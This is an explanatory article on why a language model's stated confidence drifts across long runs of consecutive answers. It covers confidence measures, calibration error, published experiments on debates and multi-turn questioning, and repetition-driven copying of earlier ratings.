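# Why a language model's stated confidence drifts over long runs of consecutive answers

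## What stated confidence is and what counts as drift

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state as a number how confident it is in an answer. This number, written for example as "Confidence: 85%", is its stated confidence, and a series of consecutive answers is a run. Drift is a systematic change in stated confidence with position in the run that the difficulty of the questions does not explain. For example, suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions in a single conversation, rating its confidence after each, and nobody marks its answers along the way. If its ratings average 81% on the first ten questions and 89% on the last ten, and the last ten are no easier than the first, its stated confidence has drifted up. Ratings can also drift down, or settle on a single number that the model then repeats.

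Drift matters to anyone who acts on the ratings. If an operator sends every answer rated below 85% to a human checker, the checker will probably see fewer of the late answers in this example than of the early ones, though the model may be getting just as many wrong.

### Why earlier ratings become input

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule for the probability of a whole text: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ that is

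$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b)$$

where the upright bar means "given". In ordinary use the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, do not change during a conversation, so the model does not tire, and it does not learn in the way it learned in training. If its behaviour at question 100 differs from its behaviour at question 1, the difference has to come from the question, from chance in picking tokens, or from the preceding text.

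That preceding text is the transcript, which contains the instructions, the questions, and the model's answers and ratings. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) states the same rule for dialogue, where the model predicts each reply from the current query and all earlier queries and replies. If each exchange takes about 50 tokens, the model reads roughly 5,000 tokens before it rates answer 100, including 99 of its own ratings.

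Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes an interface that by default keeps no memory between requests, so the programmer sends the whole conversation each time. The guide also allows "synthetic" assistant messages, which Claude never wrote. An experimenter can therefore change a "95%" at question 12 to "60%" and continue from there, which gives an edited history. The experimenter can also ask question 13 in a fresh context, a new conversation with no earlier answers, and use that rating as a baseline.

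The model may not be able to detect the forgery. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from tokens that someone else supplied. Chat formats label each turn as the user's or the assistant's, but the label depends on where the text is placed, not on who wrote it.

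### Four measures of certainty

Stated confidence can be a number or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities several closed chat models wrote when asked for their confidence matched their accuracy better than their probabilities of generating those answers did. Results for the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed.

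The second measure, token probability, uses those assigned probabilities. An answer usually has several tokens, and simply multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, that gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. A high value means that the model was likely to write this wording in this context, but the wording may still be false.

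Kadavath and colleagues use a third measure, P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability the model gives to "(A)". The model does not have to write anything, because this probability is available before any token is picked.

The fourth is agreement across repeated samples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, define it as the share of independently drawn answers that match a given answer $a$:

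$$c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a^{(j)} = a]$$

If the experimenter asks the same question $m = 20$ times and 13 of the replies are "Lisbon", the confidence in "Lisbon" is 0.65.

The stated number differs from the other three measures because it normally enters the transcript and becomes input to the next rating. An experimenter can take the other three on a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. An experimenter can also measure stated confidence this way (a replay measurement), so that the run contains answers but no ratings.

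The measures can also disagree. In one condition of *Not One Belief* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia items in short conversations. On 172 of them, the likelihood of the answer rose from one turn to the next while stated confidence did not, and on 51 of those, stated confidence fell. Other model families did not show this exact pattern, but the measures still disagreed. Kim and Kang show that stated and token confidence also depend on how the experimenter measures them. Rising token probabilities over a conversation therefore do not by themselves show that stated confidence has drifted.

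### Calibration and expected calibration error

Whether a rating of 85% is too high depends on how often answers rated 85% are correct. Calibration is the agreement between the two. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

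$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Nobody can check this exactly from a finite number of answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

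$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are correct and conf is the mean confidence. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

Take a run of 100 answers with only three different ratings. The model rates 40 answers at 95%, and 32 of them (80%) are correct. It rates another 40 at 85%, and 30 (75%) are correct. It rates the last 20 at 65%, and 13 (65%) are correct. With ten bins of equal width each rating has a bin to itself:

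$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.10$$

Here the average rating is 85% and the accuracy is 75%, so the ECE equals the overall gap, but only because no bin is underconfident. ECE measures the size of each bin's gap and ignores whether the bin is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model rates half its answers at 95% and gets 85% of them right, and rates the other half at 65% and gets 75% of them right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but its ECE is still 0.10. A rise in ECE over a run therefore does not show that confidence rose.

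Small samples are a worse problem. If a perfectly calibrated model rates ten answers at 85%, its ECE can't be zero, because it can't get exactly 8.5 answers right. Chance alone gives it an ECE of about 0.09 on average. Comparing the ECE of the first ten answers with that of the last ten in a single run is therefore close to meaningless. The comparison needs many runs, with the answers pooled by position.

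### Four changes under one word

"Drift" can mean at least four different things. The figures below are invented. Each row compares the early and late parts of many pooled runs whose questions are equally hard throughout.

| What happens | Average rating | Range of ratings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average moves | 80% → 90% | 60–95% → 70–100% | 80% → 80% |
| Variety shrinks | 80% → 80% | 60–95% → 80% only | 80% → 80% |
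| Calibration worsens while the ratings stand still | 80% → 80% | 60–95% → 60–95% | 80% → 65% |
| Accuracy changes and the ratings follow | 70% → 80% | 50–90% → 60–95% | 70% → 80% |

In the simplest case of drift, average stated confidence changes over a run of equally hard questions. Real questions are rarely equally hard, so a baseline of the same questions asked in fresh contexts is used to control for difficulty. Suppose stated confidence rises from 81% to 89% during the run, while the same questions get 80% and 83% in fresh contexts. The excess over the baseline grows from 1 point to 6, so the drift is 5 points, not 8. Shuffling the order of the questions across many runs also controls for difficulty.

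Lock-in is a loss of variety in which a run settles on one rating or a narrow band of ratings. Repetition counts as lock-in only when it exceeds what the same model does in fresh contexts, because models use few numbers to begin with. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, with one question per prompt. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions. If its ratings in a run kept that frequency and were independent of one another, any given stretch of five would be all 100s about 15% of the time.

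Lock-in also shows why calibration alone is a poor guide. In the second row of the table, a model that writes 80% after every answer and gets 80% right has an ECE of zero, but its ratings no longer help identify the wrong answers. This can be detected with a ranking measure, usually AUROC, which is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. AUROC falls to 0.5 (chance) when all ratings are equal.

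In the third row, the model's accuracy falls but its ratings stay the same, so strictly there is no drift in stated confidence. The fourth row is benign, because the model gets better at the task, perhaps because the earlier questions make the format clear, and its ratings rise to match. This still counts as drift under the definition used here, since the ratings change with position. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts a change in confidence only if accuracy does not change correspondingly. A reader needs accuracy figures to tell the first row from the fourth.

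### Kinds of run

Harshavardhan's runs have five turns, all on one question. The model answers, and four neutral follow-ups ask it to elaborate or to explain its reasoning. The drift score is the confidence at the fifth turn minus the confidence at the first:

$$\text{CDS} = \text{conf}(r_5 \mid C_4) - \text{conf}(r_1 \mid C_0)$$

where $r_t$ is the reply at turn $t$ and $C_{t-1}$ the conversation before it. Difficulty cancels out, because the question stays the same. But each reply after the first builds on the one before, and the model has had more room to work the answer out, so a change of confidence may be a change of mind about that one answer. In a quiz of 100 different questions, answer 40 usually has no bearing on whether answer 41 is true. It can at most be a clue to how well the model does on this sort of question. A result from a run on one question may not carry over to a run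 of different ones.

Some runs on a single question also add new evidence. Zhang and colleagues have the model guess a hidden object or city as hints accumulate, so its confidence should rise. They check that the hints cause the rise, rather than the number of turns, by replacing a real hint with a placebo exchange that adds text but no information.

Runs also differ in whether they include feedback, meaning information in the transcript about whether earlier answers were correct. *REHEARSE* (2025) supplies it deliberately by scoring the model's earlier confidence ratings and putting a short written summary of that experience before later questions. The opening example has no feedback. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, falls between the two. Three small open models repeated a simple tool call over long series of trials, with failure rates between 20% and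 0.01%. No one graded the models, but a failed call returned an invalid result, which gave them some feedback about the tool. Mao's software also kept only a limited window of the conversation and summarised the rest, so the models could not see the whole history in late trials.

### The competing explanations

Researchers have proposed, or could reasonably propose, the following reasons why ratings drift:

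- Pattern continuation: ratings in one format pile up in the transcript, and the model writes another like them whatever the current question is.
- Belief updating without feedback: the questions and answers so far hold indirect evidence about how well the model is likely to do, and its confidence responds to that evidence (if it does so coherently, the expected next belief equals the present one, which is the martingale property).
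- Belief updating with feedback: the transcript reports which answers were right, and the ratings move towards that record.
- Attachment to earlier answers: the model rates an answer more highly because the answer stands in the transcript as its own, an effect that Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured on single questions at 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how they asked.
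- Rating by comparison: the model rates each answer relative to the ones before it, so that a middling question gets a higher rating after a string of hard ones.
- The growing conversation: a longer transcript changes how well the model handles the current question, and earlier mistakes stay in view.

Several of these can act in the same run, sometimes in opposite directions. Harshavardhan lists an upward pull from a model's repeated exposure to its own claims and a downward pull from norms of modesty in the human conversations it trained on. Average confidence that stays flat over 100 questions could therefore mean either that there is no effect or that two effects cancel out.

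## How stated confidence has been seen to move

Stated confidence rose in some published experiments, fell in others, and often hardly changed. These experiments mostly cover between two and twenty ratings, and in many of them the model keeps returning to a single question. The most direct test of drift would track stated confidence answer by answer through dozens or hundreds of different questions in one conversation, without feedback. No paper, forum post or laboratory report seems to have done this.

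### The longest runs of rated answers

Most large collections of answers with confidence ratings do not come from runs of consecutive answers. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a forum post by an engineer, asked four recent models 640 questions in all and requested a confidence rating each time, but gave every question its own context window. The engineer also switched off the memory feature that carries information between chats, because it made responses "artificially consistent" from one session to the next. The post gives no figures for this effect, but the observation is a hint that a model's answers grow more alike when it has access to earlier ones.

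The longest real runs come from a memory experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026). Six open models from the Gemma and Llama families each worked through a list of word pairs. The experimenters supplied both words for half the pairs, and the model made up the second word for the other half. Later in the same conversation, the model judged, pair by pair, where the second word had come from and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. Each of the 4,800 conversations contained 10 or 20 of these rated judgements.

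The odds of a higher rating were about 6% lower in the longer conversations, a difference that was barely significant even with 72,000 judgements. This compares short conversations with long ones, so it does not show how ratings changed within a run. The longer list also gives the model more to remember, which is a good reason for lower confidence even without drift.

In a companion experiment, Ranjan and colleagues tested one pair at a time and varied only the layout. The model completed the pair, rated how related the words were, named the source and rated its confidence, either all in a single reply or in separate turns with the earlier turns in view. Using separate turns raised the confidence ratings but made them a worse guide to correctness in some models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, higher confidence went with correct judgements in the single reply but with incorrect ones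 in separate turns. More conversation therefore went with higher ratings in this experiment and slightly lower ratings in the other.

### Five turns on one question

The self-anchoring study by Harshavardhan looks at stated confidence more directly, in three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has three conditions:

- The model answers a question once, in a fresh context.
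- The model answers and then gets the four follow-up prompts in the same conversation.
- The model answers the same question five times, each time in a fresh context.

The five fresh contexts show how much the ratings vary by chance. If the ratings change more than that within the conversation, the conversation is probably the cause.

Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but, because of cost, used only 15 per model in the conversation condition: five factual, five technical and five open-ended, with no single correct answer. The table shows the average change in stated confidence from the first answer to the fifth, in percentage points.

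| Model | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All 15 in conversation | Five fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Before collecting the data, Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise in all three models. Only Claude's changed by a statistically significant amount, and it fell. If Claude's confidence had no real tendency to change, a shift at least this large would still occur about 3% of the time. With three models tested, there is about a 14% chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the result is suggestive at best. The fresh contexts give it some support, because Claude's ratings moved significantly less there.

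Almost all of Claude's fall in confidence comes from the five open-ended questions, where it fell from about 87% to about 78%. The spread of the results suggests that confidence fell by similar amounts on all five. The reported standard deviation is 5.1 points. It would be about 4.6 if confidence had fallen 9.4 points on each of the five and stayed the same on the other ten, and about 12 if a single question had accounted for the whole fall.

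On factual and technical questions, all three models started at about 98 to 100% confidence. Their ratings had almost no room to rise but plenty of room to fall, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence against upward pressure on confidence and stronger evidence against downward pressure. Whatever lowered Claude's ratings on open-ended questions did not lower its ratings on factual ones.

The meaning of an 87% rating is also unclear when a question has no correct answer. Claude may have been rating how complete or defensible its view was, and elaborating on a view tends to bring up exceptions. One of the follow-up prompts was "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?" Harshavardhan treats this prompt as neutral, but answering it involves naming weak points, which then stay in the transcript. The prompt can't fully explain the fall in Claude's ratings, because GPT-5.2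 and Gemini got it too and their ratings did not fall on these questions.

A more basic problem is that the paper's description of its method does not explain where some of the confidence ratings came from. According to the paper, they come from the model's replies to this prompt, which appears exactly once in each conversation. But measuring a change from the first turn to the fifth requires two ratings, and the paper also reports calibration error at all five turns. Harshavardhan has put the code and data online, so someone could check.

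### Why the calibration results are doubtful

In the study's five fresh contexts, Gemini's expected calibration error fell from .327 on the first repetition to .005 on the second and stayed there. In the conversation, it was about .33 at both the first and last turns. Harshavardhan concludes that Gemini's calibration naturally improves when it is asked a question again, and that a conversation full of its own earlier answers prevents this improvement.

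Repetition in fresh contexts can't improve anything, because each context contains no trace of the earlier ones. The fifth repetition is the same to the model as the first, and only the experimenter's labels put the five in order.

Two other models also showed no such improvement. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) put the same 10,000 reasoning questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in six separate rounds, shuffling the order each time. GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged 94% in every round, and its accuracy was 35%. GPT-4o's average confidence stayed at 93% or 94%, and its accuracy stayed between 63% and 65%.

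A change in how the answers were scored would explain Gemini's numbers much better. Suppose Gemini states a confidence of about 100% on all 15 questions, and the scoring counts the ten factual and technical answers as right and the five open-ended answers as wrong. All the ratings then fall in one bin, and the error is

$$\text{ECE} = \left|\tfrac{10}{15} - 1\right| \approx .333$$

If the scoring counts all 15 answers as right, the error is about zero. The error is close to .333 in the first repetition and close to zero in the other four, so treating five answers differently would produce the whole "improvement" without any change in the model. So would leaving those five answers out of the later calculations. The paper offers some support for this reading. It reports accuracy scores near zero for Claude's open-ended answers, and notes that scores on these questions are potentially noisy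 and that the sharp drop occurs mainly there.

The scores from the conversations look just as odd. The text describes Gemini's calibration error there as flat, but the full figures for the five turns are .331, .199, .332, .066 and .333. The other two models show the same pattern, with lower error at the second and fourth turns than at the other three. GPT-5.2 ends at .629. With ratings this high, that would mean the scoring counted nine or ten of its 15 answers as wrong, including factual or technical ones. Perhaps the scoring marked some replies to the follow-ups wrong because they never restated the answer.

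The paper reports that calibration error differed significantly across the five turns for Claude and GPT-5.2, but its p-values and effect sizes fit a comparison of three groups of five questions, not one of five turns. The factual, technical and open-ended categories would give three such groups, so the tests probably show that calibration differed between kinds of question, which is no evidence of drift. For Gemini's test of confidence change, the abstract gives a t statistic of 0.38 and the body gives 1.47. The first figure seems to be the effect size (0.379) copied into the wrong place. Gemini's change is not significant with either value.

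None of this affects the confidence ratings, which don't depend on the scoring. The fall in Claude's stated confidence on open-ended questions is therefore still a small preliminary result, but the calibration findings are best set aside until someone rescores the answers.

### Rising confidence in debates

The clearest rises in stated confidence come from debates, which are a somewhat different setting from a quiz. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models debated each other in three rounds (opening, rebuttal and closing). In each round, each model privately stated its chance of winning as a percentage. In debates between different models, the average stated chance rose from 72.9% at the opening to 83.3% at the closing.

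Since only one side can win a debate, the two sides' stated chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%. An average above 50% therefore shows overconfidence, even without an answer key. This is clearest when a model debates an identical copy of itself, because neither debater is more capable. In those debates, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2% by the closing round.

The experimenters then told the models that the odds were even. Average confidence started at exactly 50%, rose to 55.8% after the rebuttals and ended at 57.1%, though the last increase was not statistically significant. The information therefore lowered the starting point and reduced the rise from 11 points to 7, but did not eliminate it. The standard deviation of the ratings also fell, from 13.6 points to 9.0. It stayed at about 15 in the copy debates without this information, so confidence can rise without the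 ratings converging.

The rise is probably not mainly due to models stating high confidence to impress the other side. When the experimenters made the bets public, average stated confidence went from 63.5% to 74.2%, nearly the same change as with private bets.

These debates show that a model's stated confidence can rise during a conversation without good reason, but they do not show whether the earlier ratings, the model's own arguments or its assigned role caused the rise. The experimenters assign the model a side, and in every round it writes new arguments for that side, which are then in its context when it makes its next estimate. It also reads counterarguments, which it may underrate because it has just been told to defeat them. The number it gives is its estimated chance of winning, which can be higher than the chance it would give its position of being true. A quiz of unrelated questions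 has none of these features, so the debates do not prove that confidence grows whenever a model keeps rating itself.

### Smaller models and failed measurements

The direction also differs between small open models in the same experiment. *Not One Belief* reports that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after follow-up messages in all six of its dataset tests. The fall still averaged 13 points after a correction for answer length. No other model family showed a reliable fall. The stated confidence of Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, rose after all four main follow-up messages. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed a slight rise after one of the messages.

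The same paper shows that a measurement problem can easily look like drift. The small model Llama-3 appeared to lose 54 points of confidence, but its ratings were clustered at zero, and the paper marks them as untrustworthy. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the software failed to read a rating in 96% of the replies that were cut off because the model had put the rating inside its reasoning. If such failures become more common as a conversation gets longer, the average of the remaining ratings can change even if the model's confidence stays the same.

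The table puts these results side by side. Where a study had several conditions, it gives the range.

| Study | Models | What the model rated | Ratings per conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harshavardhan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One answer, with elaborations | 5 turns | −3.2 points |
| Harshavardhan | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One answer, with elaborations | 5 turns | +0.7 and +0.1, not significant |
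| *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* | Ten models | Its chance of winning a debate | 3 | +7 to +11 points |
| *Not One Belief* | Qwen2.5-7B | One trivia answer | 2 | About −13 points |
| *Not One Belief* | Phi-4 | One trivia answer | 2 | Up |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Six open models | Judgements about different words | 10 or 20 | Slightly lower in longer conversations |

Only the memory experiment comes close to the quiz of different questions, and it doesn't follow the ratings from start to finish.

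### What an explanation has to cover

An explanation of drift has to account for both Claude's falling confidence on open-ended questions and the debaters' rising confidence that they would win. A tendency to grow surer as a model reads more of its own text would explain only the rise, and a tendency to grow more modest as a conversation goes on would explain only the fall. Several causes may act at once, with the task determining which is strongest, or a single cause, such as a pull towards whatever the transcript already contains, may push confidence either way. People's confidence can also fall over a long series of answers. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people judging 50 product reviews became steadily less confident while their accuracy rose slightly.

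Claude and GPT-5.2 received the same kinds of follow-up prompt, but Claude's confidence on open-ended questions fell while GPT-5.2's rose, although the rise was small and rests on only five questions. The conversations were equally long, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Harshavardhan suggests that training may have taught the models to hedge differently, but nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models differently. Models also start from very different ratings. In the memory experiment, the odds of a higher rating were about 40 times greater for the most confident model than for the least confident one, a much larger effect than that of conversation length. An average over several models can therefore hide movements in opposite directions, and each model needs its own baseline from fresh contexts.

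Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, so the lack of a rise on easy questions is hard to interpret. If a model rates nearly every factual answer at 99%, no experiment on those questions can detect an upward push of 5 points. A fair test needs questions on which the model states mid-range confidence in a fresh context.

The changes seen in short conversations can't continue at the same rate. Claude's confidence on open-ended questions fell by about 2.4 points per turn, which would bring it to zero after about 33 more turns. In the debates between identical models, confidence rose by about 5.6 points per round and would pass 100% within five more rounds. Conversations of three or five turns are too short to show when the change slows, stops or reverses.

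## Continuing a repeated output pattern

Pattern continuation is the simplest proposed cause because it doesn't depend on the current question. If it occurs, the confidence rating at question 60 is partly copied from the ratings before it.

### How one line makes the next more likely

Take a run in which the model has rated 12 answers, nine of them at 85%, and has just written its 13th answer. Language models of the usual design rely on attention. At each position in the text, units called attention heads take a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The next rating then comes about roughly like this:

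1. The model writes "Confidence:", which is almost certain after 12 answers in that format.
2. Every earlier rating already carries a trace of the text before it. When the model processed each "85", some attention heads brought in information from the "Confidence:" just in front of it.
3. At the new "Confidence:", other heads give a high weight to positions with that trace, which are the 12 earlier ratings.
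4. Those heads bring forward whatever stands there. Since nine of the 12 ratings are 85, the score for "85" rises the most.
5. Later parts of the network combine this with what the model has computed about the current question, and the result is a probability for each possible rating.
6. If the software picks 85, ten of the 13 earlier ratings are now 85, and the pull is slightly stronger next time.

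Induction heads are attention heads that find and copy earlier text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this copying depends on the trace each token carries of the token before it. They blocked attention from each token to the one directly before it in LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. This made the effect of repetition on the next token about ten times weaker.

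The whole line can become more likely even if the model is no more inclined to choose the number in it. The probability of the line is the probability of its format times the probability of the number given the format. If the probability of the format rises from .5 to 1 while the probability of 85 given the format stays at .2, the probability of the line doubles from .1 to .2. Only the probability of the number given the format is relevant to drift.

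### Experiments on repeated sentences

Researchers first studied this effect as a fault in text generation. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated why language models get stuck repeating the same sentence. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 random strings of words, repeated each one 100 times, and measured the probability of every token in every copy.

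Xu and colleagues inserted copies of a sentence by hand and measured how the probabilities of its tokens changed. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off, a pattern they call the self-reinforcement effect. The probability of the repeated sentence also rose in an example they show of a loop the model wrote by itself.

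The effect was stronger for sentences that were initially more likely. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. If the same holds for ratings, repeating a rating the model often gives, such as "95%", would raise its probability more than repeating an unusual one, such as "62%". But the experiment compared separate sentences, not alternative endings to the same line. Yan and colleagues also found that in larger models, repetition raises the probability of even random strings from near zero to near one. They suggest that the difference between the two results may come from the size of the models and of their training data.

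Yan and colleagues tested open models from the OPT and LLaMA families, ranging from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from .03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence raised its probability considerably in every model they tried.

In a quiz, the question and answer change each time, and only the rating line repeats. Yan and colleagues tested a closer match to this pattern, which they illustrate with "Apple is red", "Orange is red", "Banana is red". They kept a short phrase fixed at the end of each example and replaced everything before it with random tokens. The fixed phrase became more likely with each example, and the increase was larger for longer phrases.

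Repeating just two fixed tokens was enough to produce the effect. When the tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. In a rating line, the number comes directly after "Confidence:", the arrangement that had the stronger effect. The effect also grew with model size, at least among these models, so there is no reason to expect it only in small ones.

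Language models continue repeated patterns partly because words recur in ordinary text. Whole sentences rarely do. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in Xu and colleagues' training text repeat the sentence before, so the model is unlikely to have learned to loop from examples of repeated sentences. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. A model therefore predicts such text better if it raises the probability of words it has already seen. To check this, they trained small models of 267 million parameters on text in which they had hidden the words that were about to recur. These models predicted worse than models trained with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden.

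Training can also weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues largely removed the self-reinforcement by continuing to train their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to make each further copy less likely than the last. Developers of current chat models may have done something similar, but that wouldn't necessarily protect ratings. Xu and colleagues point out that names and set phrases have to recur, and they designed their training to leave such repetition alone. A confidence line the user has requested after every answer is also repetition that the model ought to produce.

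### When the question still matters

In these experiments the text before the repeated part was either identical or random, so the model had little else to base its output on. A real question can call for a different output. Yan and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B on 1,140 such questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question followed up to five solved examples. In one version, the experimenters reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always D.

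After one to five examples whose answer was D, the model correctly answered 59, 66, 71, 76 and 77% of the questions whose correct answer was D, compared with 60% after five ordinary examples. On questions whose answer was A, B or C, it got 58% right after five D examples and 64% after five ordinary ones. The repeated letter therefore made the model more likely to answer D, but it still answered most of the other questions correctly. The near-certainty of "Answer is A" is a poor guide to how strongly repetition affects the answer when there is a question to consider.

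This shift could come from reasonable inference as well as copying. Someone who sees five examples in a row with the answer D might reasonably suspect that the quiz has a lot of Ds. Similarly, a row of high ratings may suggest that the questions are easy, so a model could continue the row for either reason.

In another version, Yan and colleagues added an empty phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice." before the answer whenever the correct answer was D. They also added the phrase to the test questions. After one example, the model got 64% of the D questions right, compared with 60% without the phrase. The tendency to repeat a pattern can therefore depend on a feature of the question as well as on the answer line. In a mixed quiz, a model might copy its earlier history ratings on history questions and its earlier chemistry ratings on chemistry questions. Its ratings would then look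 sensitive to the subject even if it had stopped judging individual answers.

### More than one mechanism behind the same repetition

Identical repeated text can come from different processes inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied three open Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Most of their detailed results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and let it continue, always taking the most probable token. It fell into a loop 82% of the time.

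A second prompt for each loop contained only the looping text, written out twice. The model continued both prompts with the same words. It gave those words a high probability from the first repetition when the loop had developed from ordinary text, but when the prompt was only the looping text, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply around the second repetition.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated whether each attention head made the model more likely to continue the loop or to leave it. Two heads promoted continuing it in both conditions, and they became most active once the text contained two copies. Other heads mattered in only one condition. With the copied prompt, a few heads promoted leaving the loop, and their number and strength grew with each repetition. In the smallest model, the two conditions looked more alike.

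This evidence for several mechanisms is indirect. The researchers inferred each head's contribution by translating its output into token probabilities, and they did not switch heads off to see whether the loop stopped. But their test with random sampling also points to different processes. When the prompt contained several copies of the looping text and nothing else, sampling barely changed what the model repeated. When the loop had grown out of ordinary text, the model usually kept repeating under sampling, but often repeated something else.

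A run of identical confidence ratings isn't enough to establish why the model gave them. A model may write 95% twenty times because it would have given 95% to each question in a fresh context, or it may have assessed only the first three questions individually and copied the rating from then on. These experiments show that a mechanism for copying exists, but they didn't measure stated confidence, so they don't show how strongly that mechanism affects ratings.

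### A simple copying model

It helps to write down what copying would do to a run. Let $f_t(r)$ be the probability that the model gives question $t$ the rating $r$ in a fresh context, and let $s_t(r)$ be the share of earlier ratings in the run that equal $r$. A simple copying model mixes the two:

$$p_t(r) = (1-w)\,f_t(r) + w\,s_t(r)$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0 (no copying) to 1 (only copying). The first rating has no predecessors, so it comes from the fresh-context distribution alone. This formula is a reasoning aid, and nobody has derived it from a real model's internals.

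As an illustration, suppose a model only ever writes 90 or 70. In a fresh context it writes 90 with probability .6 and 70 with probability .4 on every question, so its average rating is 82. With $w = 0.5$ and three earlier ratings of 90, the probability of another 90 is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8$$

With three earlier ratings of 70, it is only 0.3. The question is the same in both runs, but the expected rating is 86 in the first and 76 in the second.

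At $w = 1$ the model repeats its first rating forever. In 60% of runs it writes nothing but 90, and in 40% it writes nothing but 70. Every run has locked in completely, but the average over runs is still $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 70 = 82$ at every position. The same is true for any other $w$. If the average share of 90s so far is .6, the probability of another 90, averaged over runs, is

$$(1-w) \times 0.6 + w \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

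and so the average share stays at .6 after the next rating too. Copying in proportion to past shares makes runs differ from one another, but it doesn't push them in a common direction. (A certain kind of Bayesian reasoner would produce exactly the same ratings, which the next section takes up.)

The lock-in lasts only if the copying weight is high. The table gives the expected share of 90s among the first 100 ratings, depending on the first rating.

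| Copying weight $w$ | First rating was 90 | First rating was 70 | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 21% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A model can copy half of the time ($w = 0.5$) and show almost no lasting lock-in. The run keeps returning toward the fresh-context distribution, so the first rating has little effect after 100 answers. At $w = 0.9$, the first rating still has a large effect at that point.

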